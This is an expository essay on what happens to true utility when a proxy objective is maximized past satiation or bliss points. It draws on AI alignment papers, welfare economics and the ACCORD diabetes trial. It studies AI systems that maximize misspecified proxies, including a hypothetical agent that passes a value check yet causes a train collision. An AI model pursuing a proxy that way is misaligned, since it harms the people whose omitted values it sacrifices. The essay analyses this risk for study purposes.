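# Satiation and bliss points in true utility when a proxy is maximized

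## Proxies, omitted attributes and the idea of having enough

A proxy objective is a simple target that stands in for a more complicated goal, as when a person who wants to be healthy counts steps or a government that wants its citizens to live well tracks GDP. Proxies like these cover some of what people value and leave out the rest. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked what happens to the rest when someone pursues the proxy as hard as possible. People can have enough of something, so that more of it adds nothing, which is called satiation. They can also have too much of it. But much of this research starts from a mathematical model that assumes more of every valued thing is always better.

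A man has three free hours every evening, which he can spend walking or at home with his family. He wears a step counter and has decided to make its count as high as possible. His *true utility* is a function that assigns a number to how good the state of his world is, taking into account everything that matters. The step count is his *proxy*, the simpler objective that he actually maximizes, which includes only some of what matters. Walking, for x hours, is the *rewarded attribute*, the feature of the world that the proxy measures. Time with his family, y hours, is the *omitted attribute*, which is included in true utility but not in the proxy. His budget is x + y ≤ 3. Without this limit, he could raise his step count without spending less time with his family.

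The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives more examples: test scores as a proxy for education and citation counts as a proxy for good research. He calls a proxy that covers only some of the relevant attributes a "subset proxy". A proxy can also go wrong by covering every attribute but weighting them badly, or by measuring something that is merely correlated with value. The theory of omitted attributes is mostly about subset proxies.

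### The model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically. The paper is about AI systems and calls the two parties "human" and "robot", but the mathematics applies equally well to the man with the step counter.

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the human cares about. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. A cost function C assigns a number to each state, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. C is continuous and strictly increasing, so raising any one attribute while the others stay fixed always increases C. (For the evening walker, C is x + y − 3.) True utility U depends on all L attributes. The proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L, and is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it covers.

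The robot then moves the world continuously from its initial state, through feasible states only, and over time the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box and assume nothing more about the path it takes.

Their illustration is a recommendation system on a social platform. The four attributes that matter are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the unweighted sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility climbs at first, flattens out and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

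An even split gives 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the endpoint puts everything into two attributes. Each then reaches the square root of 50, about 7.07, and the total falls to about 14.1.

### Theorem 1 and why it holds

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's path converges to some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

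Suppose for contradiction that the path converges to a state s* in which some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. We can lower k slightly and keep it above the floor. Because C is strictly increasing, this reduces the cost and leaves some room in the budget. Because C is continuous, we can then raise some rewarded attribute j slightly and still have a feasible state. Lowering k doesn't change the proxy, which does not depend on k, and raising j increases the proxy, which is strictly increasing in j. The new state is therefore feasible and has a higher proxy value than s*, which contradicts the proxy being at its maximum at s*.

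If the walker spends ten minutes at home, he can give up one of them and add about a hundred steps. The same argument applies at nine minutes, at eight, and so on until he spends no time at home.

A final state at the floor is not necessarily bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it "may not even be suboptimal". In an example from Neth, whether true utility rises or falls depends on the starting point. True utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the cost constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone, so the maximizer ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, true utility drops from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero and so the loss of beauty is smaller than the gain in happiness.

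The more alarming claim associated with the paper, that maximizing a proxy can make things arbitrarily bad, comes from a separate theorem, which applies when the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also requires a joint condition on true utility and cost. Roughly, a change pushed far enough in any direction must become either too costly or undesirable. Neth objects that this condition excludes every true utility function that has a worst possible value.

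### An assumption the proof never uses

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility, like the proxy, strictly increases in every attribute. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, wrote that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work", and another listed the one about true utility among the paper's unjustified assumptions.

The proof of Theorem 1, however, never uses the assumption about true utility. It relies on the cost function, and on the proxy rising with j and not depending on k. Neth notes explicitly that only the proxy has to be strictly increasing. He does so to cover proxies that are merely correlated with value, such as a case where true utility equals x and the proxy equals y, but the theorem also holds when true utility satiates. If the walker's fitness stops improving after the first hour, or the third hour ruins his knees, he still walks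 for all three, because he maximizes the step count, which keeps rising. Satiation in true utility changes how much he gets for the evenings he gives up, but not how many he gives up.

The proof does require the proxy to be strictly increasing. If the count had a hard cap, an extra minute of walking past that cap would no longer raise the score.

### Three shapes of enough

People use the same few words for different kinds of "enough", so it helps to distinguish them by plotting true utility against x with the omitted attribute held fixed.

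True utility can rise with the amount of an attribute and then go flat. The amount at which it goes flat is the *satiation point*, and the flat stretch beyond it is the *plateau*. Suppose 100 units are divided between x and y, and true utility is min(x, 40) + 4√y. The satiation point is x = 40, because each of the first 40 units of x adds the same utility and further units add none. On the plateau, more x lowers true utility only by leaving less for y.

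True utility can also rise to a peak and then fall. The amount at the peak is the *bliss point*. Beyond it, more x is harmful in itself, even if getting it takes no resources. Salt in soup works this way, and so does walking for someone with bad knees. A simple example is −(x − 40)², which is zero at x = 40 and negative everywhere else.

With *smooth saturation*, the curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly, towards a limit that it never reaches. An example is 1 − e^(−x/20), which rises to about 0.86 over the first 40 units of x, gains only 0.13 over the next 60, and never reaches 1. Strictly speaking, nobody on this curve ever has enough. It satisfies every strict-increase assumption that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make, although a person on its upper part would find it hard to tell from a plateau.

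Diminishing returns do not imply saturation. The term 4√y flattens as y grows, but it has no upper bound.

### Ramsey's Bliss

Economists wrote about satiation long before anyone worried about AI objectives. In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall stated a "law of satiable wants", under which people have an endless variety of wants but "there is a limit to each separate want".

The word "bliss" goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to count future enjoyment for less than present enjoyment because he thought doing so was "ethically indefensible". But without this discounting, total enjoyment over an endless future can be infinite under many different plans, so the plans can't be ranked by their totals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's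 *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains, he solved this by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, B, and adding up how far each moment falls short of B. If a plan approaches the limit fast enough, its shortfalls have a finite sum, and the best plan is the one with the smallest sum.

Ramsey called that ceiling Bliss. Enjoyment might reach it at some finite amount of capital, either because further capital no longer brings more income or leisure, or because people have no use for more of either. This is a plateau in the vocabulary above. Enjoyment might instead keep approaching the ceiling without ever reaching it, which is a smooth saturation. Enjoyment doesn't fall again in either case, so Ramsey's Bliss, despite the confusing name, is not a bliss point in the sense of a peak.

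Ramsey's rule for saving is that the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (what one more pound of spending is worth), should equal Bliss minus the present rate of enjoyment. He illustrated it with invented figures for a family's yearly income, in which £200 gives 3 units of utility, £500 gives 5, and £5000 gives 8, which is Bliss. Each further unit takes more money than the last. Going from £150 to £200 adds one unit, and so does going from £2000 to £5000. By these figures, a family on £500 should spend about £200 and save about £300. Spending £200 leaves it 5 units short of Bliss, and at that level a pound is worth roughly a sixtieth of a unit, so 300 times one sixtieth equals the 5-unit shortfall. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally recommend.

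### What economists lose without non-satiation

The economists who built the modern theory of markets mostly assumed that people are never satiated. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that under certain conditions there are prices at which every market balances at once. One condition is that there is no "point of saturation", meaning that whatever a person consumes, there is something else they would like better. They added that it is enough if nobody reaches saturation with anything the economy can currently supply. Ahumada (2024), in *The Role of the Assumptions for the Existence of a General Equilibrium*, explains that in an economy without production, this means the total stock of goods must not be enough to satiate anyone. The weaker condition is therefore about scarcity more than human nature, and a very rich society could in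 principle violate it.

This assumption is also much weaker than the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Its usual modern form, local non-satiation, requires only that some better bundle of goods lies arbitrarily close to any given one. Someone who has had enough bread but would like more wine satisfies it. So does the function min(x, 40) + 4√y, because a little more y always helps, even though more x beyond 40 does nothing. Satiation in one attribute is therefore unremarkable in economics, but the theorems can fail when a person has had enough of everything.

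The main result that satiation undermines is the first welfare theorem. In *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, Border states that if everyone's utility is locally non-satiated, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The condition matters because a consumer who always wants something more spends his whole budget, and anything he would like just as well costs at least as much as what he bought. For a consumer who has had enough, something just as good may cost less than his budget, and then the cost comparison used in the proof no longer holds.

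Barnett (1973), in *The Effects of Consumer Bliss on Welfare Economics*, borrows an example from the mathematician David Gale. Mr A owns the entire stock of the only good, and Mr B owns nothing. Mr A has had enough after consuming part of the stock, so he throws the rest away. Mr B would like it, but he has nothing to offer in exchange, and Mr A wants nothing more. This equilibrium is wasteful, because giving Mr B the leftovers would help him without making Mr A worse off.

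Kenneth Arrow had earlier published a proof that satiation makes no difference to efficiency. Barnett traced the error in it to Arrow's definition of equilibrium, which sets the value of goods supplied equal to the value of goods consumed. The two are equal only if everyone spends everything. Barnett also gave a version with production, in which a factory owner who already has all he wants has no reason to run the factory well, and his employee can offer him nothing that would change his mind. He also rejected the view that non-satiation is a harmless simplification. He pointed out that assuming it for every possible distribution of wealth means assuming that nobody in the United States would be satiated by half of the nation's wealth.

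Gale's market reaches an equilibrium, but Dreze and Aumann (1986) showed in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* that a market with satiation may have no competitive equilibrium. At any prices, some traders may reach their satiation points before spending their whole budgets, and the unspent money keeps the market from clearing. Dreze and Aumann divide the excess among all the traders as dividends, so each trader's budget is the market value of what he owns plus his dividend. They had to write this transfer into the definition of equilibrium because the market does not pass unspent money to traders who still want goods.

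## What is lost when a proxy is maximized past the satiation point

In the 100-unit example, true utility is min(x, 40) + 4√y. The world starts with 20 units of x and 80 of y, so true utility is initially 20 + 4√80, or about 55.8. A maximizer whose proxy is x then takes control of all 100 units.

The maximizer turns y into x one unit at a time, and at first people benefit. Each new unit of x adds 1 to true utility, while the unit of y it replaces contributed only about a quarter of a point, because people still have plenty of y. True utility peaks when x reaches 40, at 40 + 4√60, or 71.0. The maximizer continues because the proxy can still rise. Further units of x add nothing to true utility, and each lost unit of y lowers it by more than the one before. The first ten units past the satiation point lower it by 2.7 points, and the last ten by 12.6. True utility drops below its starting level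 when x passes 84, and it ends at 40.

If people instead never have enough x, true utility is x + 4√y. This case is identical to the one with satiation until x reaches 40.

| x | y | True utility with satiation at 40 | True utility without satiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 40 | 60 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 65.3 | 85.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 57.9 | 97.9 |
| 96 | 4 | 48.0 | 104.0 |
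| 100 | 0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |

Without satiation, the best division is 96 units of x and 4 of y, which gives 104 points. The maximizer overshoots only when it moves those last 4 units from y to x, which loses 8 points and gains 4. Leaving y out of the proxy therefore loses 4 points without satiation and 31 with it, although the maximizer makes the same choice in both cases.

Satiation lowers the utility of the final state by 60 points, because 60 of its 100 units of x are worthless. It lowers the utility of the best state by only 33 points, because someone who cared about y would respond by keeping 56 more units of y. The proxy doesn't reflect when people have had enough, so satiation doesn't change what the maximizer does.

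Neth calls the gap in true utility between the best state and the final state *ideal proxy loss*, which here is 4 without satiation and 31 with it. His *actual proxy loss* is true utility at the start minus true utility at the end. With satiation it is 15.8. Without satiation it is −44.2, meaning that maximizing the proxy was far better than doing nothing. Working out what people really value, instead of relying on a proxy, takes time and money, and Neth calculates that it is worthwhile only if it lowers utility by no more than the ideal loss.

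The path from start to end depends on how much the maximizer wastes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot efficient if it does not destroy resources, so that everything it takes from omitted attributes goes into rewarded ones. The figures in the table assume an efficient robot. A wasteful one could raise x from 20 to 21 while destroying all 80 units of y, leaving true utility at 21. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people know nothing about which path the robot will take, the most they can guarantee themselves is the utility they started with, by switching it off immediately. Both kinds of robot reach the same final state, because a world with 100 units of x has no room for y.

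### Sensitivity drops to zero

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, (∂U/∂s_i)(∂C/∂s_i)⁻¹. This is roughly how much true utility rises when one more unit of the budget goes to that attribute. Every unit costs the same in the example, so the sensitivity of x is 1 below the satiation point and 0 above it. The sensitivity of y is 2/√y, which starts at 0.22 and rises as y falls.

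The claim that sensitivity is always positive assumes that true utility rises with every attribute. On a plateau in x, sensitivity to x is zero, so the unit of x that the maximizer adds there does nothing for true utility, and people lose the unit of y that it displaced.

Sensitivity also explains why x looked like a good proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designer builds the proxy from the most sensitive attributes and the robot is efficient, then within some region around the starting state, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. At the start of the example, x has a sensitivity of 1 and y has 0.22, so a designer who could reward only one of them would be right to pick x. The guarantee ends when y's sensitivity overtakes x's, which happens at x = 40 with satiation and at x = 96 without it, where 2/√y reaches 1.

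They recommend changing the proxy or stopping the robot when it leaves the region. This is harder at a sharp satiation point, because the fortieth unit of x does as much good as the first. Someone tracking the benefit of each unit would see no decline until extra units had already stopped helping.

### Diminishing returns and satiation

Some of the damage might come from diminishing returns rather than satiation, since returns can diminish without ever reaching zero. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that diminishing returns explain much of the fear of "Goodharting", or pushing a proxy so hard that it no longer serves the goal behind it. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can stand on a left or right square. It thinks the left square has a 50.1% chance of being the one that earns the reward and the right square 49.9%, and it cannot find out which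 is correct. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same, the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, but if each further turn on a square is worth very slightly less than the last, its best policy is to keep visiting both.

Armstrong concludes that if our preferences were linear and some other problems were solved, such as making sure the right goal is among the candidates, we would have nothing to fear from these extreme outcomes. The case without satiation almost fits this, since true utility is linear in x and the extreme outcome is within 4 points of the best one.

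He also suggests taking two small changes that cancel out and making both a million times larger, which will typically leave the world much worse. In the 100-unit example, gaining 1 unit of x and losing 4 of y leaves people only 0.1 points better off. After twenty such trades, they have 40 units of x and no y, and are 15.8 points worse off.

The table below keeps 4√y fixed and varies how people value x. In the last three rows, 100 units of x are worth 40 or nearly 40 points, so the final state is almost equally good in all three.

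| Value of x | Start | Best | End | Best minus end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 55.8 | 104.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| 4√x (diminishing, no limit) | 53.7 | 56.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| 40(1 − e^(−x/20)) (smooth saturation) | 61.1 | 65.6 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| min(x, 40) (plateau) | 55.8 | 71.0 | 40.0 | 31.0 |

Diminishing returns do a lot of damage without any satiation. And smooth saturation costs almost as much as a plateau.

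### What more x can never pay for

The difference between diminishing returns and satiation is clearer when the maximizer becomes more productive. Suppose that each unit of y it takes now yields k units of x instead of one, so it ends with 20 + 80k units of x. If people value x at 4√x, the extra x more than makes up for the lost y whenever k is greater than 2. If people want no more than 40 units of x, the final state is worth 40 for every k of 1 or more.

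The best state does improve with productivity. When x takes very little to produce, people can have 40 units of it and keep nearly all of their y, which gives a true utility of about 75.8. The loss from maximizing x therefore grows from 31 points towards 36 as the maximizer gets better at making x.

People who start with 20 units of x and 80 units of y can gain at most 20 points from more x, which limits how much lost y it can make up for. If they lose 10 units of y, they lose 2.3 points, and 2.3 more units of x make up for it. If they lose 40 units of y, they need 10.5 more units of x. If they lose more than about 64, no amount of x is enough.

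Economists run into the same ceiling when they price public goods such as clean air. They can ask how much people would pay to keep the good or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. People can't pay more than they have, but the compensation they would accept has no such limit. *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept* (Amiran and Hagen, 2003) showed that the gap between the two amounts can be infinite even when things people can buy partly substitute for the public good, if there is a limit to how much of the loss those things can replace. Someone at the start of the 100-unit example could pay at most 20 units of x, all the x there is, to save all of the y, but wouldn't accept any amount of x in return for losing it.

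In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call one good weakly superior to another if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. One of their examples comes from Derek Parfit, who claimed that a century of ecstasy would be a better life than an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. They argue, against some other philosophers, that the better good need not be infinitely valuable, because the value of the lesser good might not grow in proportion to its amount. If each further day of muzak and potatoes adds less value than the day before, the total may never reach the value of the century of ecstasy.

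Shrinking contributions aren't enough for this. The total must also have a limit, as it does on a plateau or under smooth saturation. Only smooth saturation strictly fits their definition, because they assume that more of each good is always better.

James Griffin, whom Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, believed in superior goods but explicitly denied that the lesser good has to lose value as it accumulates. He thought it could keep its full value and still never add up to the greater good. If a proxy rewarded such a lesser good, gains in it could compensate for losses of the greater good only up to the same limit, even without satiation.

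### When the end is worse than the start

There is a simple condition for when maximizing the proxy does more harm than good, if true utility is additive. This means that it has the form f(x) + g(y), so that the value of y doesn't depend on how much x people have. Let F be the value of f on its plateau, and let the world start at x₀ and y₀. The maximizer pushes y to its lower bound b, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, and takes x past the satiation point. True utility starts at f(x₀) + g(y₀) and ends at F + g(b). The end is worse than the start exactly when

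g(y₀) − g(b) > F − f(x₀).

The left side is what people lose when all the y is gone, and the right side is what they gain when x reaches the plateau. In the example, they lose 35.8 and gain 20, for a net loss of 15.8. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the budget, as long as the budget is large enough for x to reach the plateau. If the world starts on the plateau, the right side is zero, so the maximizer does harm whenever it displaces any y that people value.

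In the example, maximizing x produces a state worth 40, which is less than any starting division of the 100 units that includes both x and y. Giving everything to y is also worth 40, so people end up no better off than if they had no x at all. Without satiation, maximizing x makes things worse only if the world starts with fewer than 16 units of y.

Neth gives two more general conditions under which proxies fail. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has some omitted attribute above its lower bound. It guarantees that the maximizer does not reach any of these states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. It guarantees that the maximizer lowers true utility from its present level.

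The 100-unit example satisfies Minimal Balance with or without satiation, because the best state contains 60 units of y with satiation and 4 without it. It satisfies Actual Balance only with satiation. The start is worth 55.8 points. With y at zero, people can get at most 40 points if they have enough x at 40 units, and 100 points if they never have enough.

When true utility is additive and the proxy omits only one attribute, y, satiation in x guarantees Minimal Balance, provided that people value y at all and the budget is large enough to take x past its satiation point. In any state with no y, some resources must be either unused or spent on surplus x, and people would be better off if some of those resources went to y.

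Satiation does not guarantee Actual Balance. If people value y at only a tenth of a point per unit, so that true utility is min(x, 40) + 0.1y, utility starts at 28, could reach 46, and ends at 40 when the proxy is maximized. The final state is 6 points below the best one but still 12 points above the start.

With several omitted attributes, Actual Balance can fail even though the maximizer does harm. Suppose people have ten omitted goods worth 3 points each, and enough x would be worth 20 more points. If giving up any one of the goods freed the resources to provide enough x, people would gain 17 points overall, so Actual Balance fails for each good. But the maximizer takes all ten, which leaves people 10 points worse off, since they lose 30 points and gain 20.

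Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. Given the condition for additive utility, this argument seems least convincing for people who have very little of what the proxy rewards. They have the most to gain from it, so the right side of the inequality is large for them.

### When overshooting costs nothing

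Overshooting does no harm if the extra x displaces nothing that people value. Suppose the world starts with 20 units of x, 30 of y and 50 unused, and the maximizer leaves the y alone. True utility rises from 41.9 to 61.9 as x goes from 20 to 40, then stays at 61.9 while the maximizer uses the remaining 30 units to take x to 70. The impact-minimizing robot that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose would leave y alone in this way, because it holds every omitted attribute constant.

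The last 30 units of x leave people no worse off than at the start, but their utility could have been 71.0 if those units had gone into y. So the ideal loss is still 9.1. This loss disappears only if the unused resources have no better use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

The other harmless case is when people can have enough y as well. If true utility is min(x, 40) + min(y, 40), it starts at 60 and rises to 80 at x = 40. It stays at 80 until x = 60, because people still have at least 40 units of y. The sensitivity of both attributes is zero on this stretch.

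The flat stretch is 20 units wide because people have 100 units and need only 80 in total. With fewer than 80 units there would be no flat stretch. With 1,000 units it would run from x = 40 to x = 960.

The maximizer continues through the flat stretch because the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. Past x = 60, true utility falls by one point per unit, returning to its starting level at x = 80 and ending at 40. With 1,000 units, it would still end at 40, but later. A larger surplus gives people more time to notice and stop, but they can't notice any change in true utility while x crosses the flat stretch.

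### If many states are perfect

Satiation might also offer some protection, because people who are easily satisfied are harder to disappoint. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a result along these lines. In its setup, researchers train an AI agent but can't make its values identical to human values. They can only check that the two match in most states of the world.

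In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, and people rate each from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. An agent passes the check if its ratings differ from theirs in at most a share β of the states. Its values are *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit, whatever its optimization method and the initial probabilities.

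If people rate no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can cause a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the collision 1 will cause the collision. This agent would still pass a check that allows one error in four states.

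Theorem 4.2 applies when people do rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall. A catastrophic agent can then pass the check if and only if β is at least (n + 1)/N, where n is the number of perfect states and N is the number of all states. The agent has to overrate one of the worst states and underrate every perfect state, because any state it also rated as perfect would be among the states it rates highest, and it might end up there. If people rated the best switch setting 1 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic agent would need two errors instead of one.

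The more states people rate as perfect, the looser the check can be. But satiation in a single attribute adds few perfect states or none. In whole units, 100 units can be divided between x and y in 101 ways. If people can have enough of both and true utility is min(x, 40) + min(y, 40), scaled so that the best score is 1, then 21 of the divisions are perfect. A catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about 22 of the 101 divisions, or 22%. If people can have enough of x but not of y, and true utility is min(x, 40) + 4√y, only one division is perfect, and a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about only two.

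Theorem 4.2 places no restriction on where the agent's values come from, so it formally covers an agent that omits y. But it offers little reassurance about such an agent, because it concerns agents that agree with people in most states and are badly wrong in a few, while leaving out an attribute can change the ratings everywhere. If people can have enough of both x and y, an agent that rates each division x/100 disagrees with them about all 101 divisions.

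This agent is also catastrophic by the paper's definition, because it ends up with a true utility of 40, the lowest among the 101 divisions. Any check that compared its ratings with people's would catch it. But people often use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and in those cases they have no true ratings to compare with.

In a separate model, Cross and colleagues assume that the agent values every attribute people value but may trade them off at different rates. They also assume that true utility strictly increases in every attribute, which rules out satiation points. Even in this model, an agent that values both x and y could prefer 100 units of x and no y to everything else.

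An agent that passes the check can still be unsafe, because it can make things much worse without being catastrophic. The theorems show that catastrophic agents exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

Perfect states no longer protect against catastrophic agents in the paper's continuous model, where the check ignores disagreements smaller than some tolerance. However strict the check, and however many states people rate as perfect, some catastrophic agent passes. The proof constructs an agent whose ratings have a spike at one of the worst states, narrow enough for the check to miss. The perfect states don't prevent this, because the agent can rate each of them below 1 by less than the tolerance.

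## When more of the rewarded thing does harm

Past a bliss point, extra x does harm in itself, in addition to displacing y. Suppose people in the 100-unit example value x at 2x − x²/40 instead of min(x, 40). This curve also reaches 40 at x = 40, but then it falls. It equals 40 − (x − 40)²/40, so the harm grows with the square of the overshoot. Overshooting by ten units lowers the value of x by 2.5 points, by twenty units 10 points, and by sixty units 90 points.

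| x | y | Value of x | Value of y | True utility with a bliss point | True utility with a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 30.0 | 35.8 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| 35 | 65 | 39.4 | 32.2 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| 40 | 60 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 30.0 | 25.3 | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 57.9 |
| 100 | 0 | −50.0 | 0.0 | −50.0 | 40.0 |

True utility peaks at 71.6, near x = 35, and drops below its starting level just past x = 50. The maximizer keeps going until true utility is −50, the lowest that any division of the 100 units gives. People would be better off with no x and no y, which gives a utility of 0.

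Between the bliss point and the end, true utility falls by 121 points. Lost y accounts for 31 of them, exactly as on the plateau, and excess x accounts for the other 90. Over the first ten units past the bliss point, lost y lowers utility by 2.7 points and excess x lowers it by 2.5. Over the last ten units, lost y lowers it by 12.6 points and excess x by 27.5.

If true utility plateaus, the final state is worth 40 however productive the maximizer is. If it has a bliss point instead, a maximizer that gets two units of x for each unit of y ends with 180 units of x and a true utility of −450. The loss grows without limit as the maximizer's resources grow. Unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about arbitrarily bad outcomes, this is true even if y can't fall below zero.

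### Why the best amount is below the bliss point

People would choose their bliss point if money were no object. When resources are limited, they should stop earlier.

At the bliss point, x stops helping, so the last unit before it adds almost nothing. In the example, the fortieth unit of x adds 0.025 points, while the same resources would add 0.26 points if used for y. Trading x for y keeps adding points until x falls to about 35, where one more unit of either adds about a quarter of a point.

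Let f(x) be the value of x, a smooth curve that peaks at the bliss point, and g(y) the value of y. Suppose a unit of each costs the same and the best division of the budget includes some of both. Then f′(x) = g′(y) at that division, because otherwise moving a little of the budget from one to the other would help. If people would still like more y, g′(y) is positive, so f′(x) is positive too, and the best x is below the bliss point.

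The gap depends on how scarce resources are. The best amount of x is about 31 with a budget of 50 units and 38.7 with a budget of 1,000. It reaches 40 only if people have also had enough y. The function min(x, 40) has no gap at a budget of 100, because the fortieth unit of x still adds a full point.

### Throwing the surplus away

The 90 points of damage arise only if people have to keep the surplus. Economists call it *free disposal* when people can throw away any amount of a good at no cost. Mr A did this in Gale's example when he threw out the stock he didn't want. With free disposal, utility levels off at the bliss point instead of falling. Someone who has 100 units of x can use 40 and discard 60, so x is worth 40 points to them instead of −50.

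Free disposal doesn't recover the 31 points of lost y, because throwing x away doesn't turn it back into y.

If disposal itself lowers utility, it removes only part of the damage. Suppose discarding a unit of x lowers utility by half a point. People then keep surplus units up to x = 50, beyond which keeping another unit would hurt them more than discarding it, and they discard the rest. They lose 2.5 points from the ten surplus units they keep and 25 from discarding the other fifty, for a total of 27.5 instead of 90.

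Some surpluses can't be discarded. The walker with bad knees can't undo his third hour of walking, and a cook can't take the salt out of the soup. Other surpluses can be discarded, but if the proxy counts the x that people have rather than the x produced, every unit they throw away lowers the score, and the maximizer has a reason to stop them.

### A bliss point for each person or for the total

So far, x has been a single total. If two people each have a bliss point of 20 units, a total of 40 is ideal only if they share it equally. Suppose each person values their own share xᵢ at 2xᵢ − xᵢ²/20. With 20 units each, they get 20 points apiece, for the same total of 40 points as in the example. If one person has all 40 units, both get 0 points, because the harm from that person's last 20 units cancels the good from the first 20, and the other person has nothing. A proxy that counts total x gives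 both arrangements the same score.

Two people can also have different bliss points, say 10 and 30. Giving each of them the average, 20 units, is 10 too many for one and 10 too few for the other, so each loses 5 points.

The total need not have a bliss point even when every person has one. If 100 units of x go to five people who each want 20, nobody gets too much. A total can also have a bliss point when no individual does. Every driver might gain from driving more, but beyond some level of traffic, extra cars slow everyone down.

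### The ACCORD trial

Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes try to lower glycated hemoglobin (A1C), a marker of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Here the reduction in A1C is the rewarded attribute and the patient's health is true utility. Observational studies had suggested that lower was better, since each additional percentage point of A1C was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. Some guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for selected patients, despite little evidence from trials.

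The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial tested this by pushing A1C towards normal. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports the results. The trial enrolled 10,251 people in the United States and Canada who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Their average age was 62 and their median A1C was 8.1%. Researchers randomly assigned them to intensive therapy, with a target A1C below 6.0%, or standard therapy, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors saw the intensive group every month at first and then every two months, and changed their drugs or doses an average of 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times for the standard group. After a year, median A1C was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

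After an average of 3.5 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. This was a 22% higher death rate, or one extra death for every 95 people treated. The main outcome, which combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, occurred in 352 people in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks but more cardiovascular deaths. In January 2008, the trial's safety committee recommended ending the intensive regimen, and the researchers ended it the next month, 17 months early.

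The evidence for extra deaths is not conclusive. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 1% to 46%, and death from any cause was a secondary outcome. The researchers calculated that their 15 tests of secondary outcomes and subgroups had a 54% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result by chance, if the tests were independent.

The gap persisted for a while after doctors relaxed the intensive group's treatment. NEJM Clinician reported that 7.6% of the intensive group and 6.4% of the standard group had died at five years. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found no remaining difference in deaths from all causes, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more frequent in the intensive group.

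### Low blood sugar or the means of lowering it

These results have two main explanations, which correspond to the two losses in the 100-unit example. A1C might have a bliss point, below which lowering it further is harmful in itself. Or lower A1C might be fine, and the harm came from what patients gave up to lower it. The drugs caused weight gain and hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Each year, 3.1% of the intensive group needed medical help for hypoglycemia, compared with 1.0% of the standard group.

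ACCORD randomized patients to treatment strategies, not to A1C levels. It is therefore good evidence that the more aggressive strategy was worse for these patients, but it can't show why.

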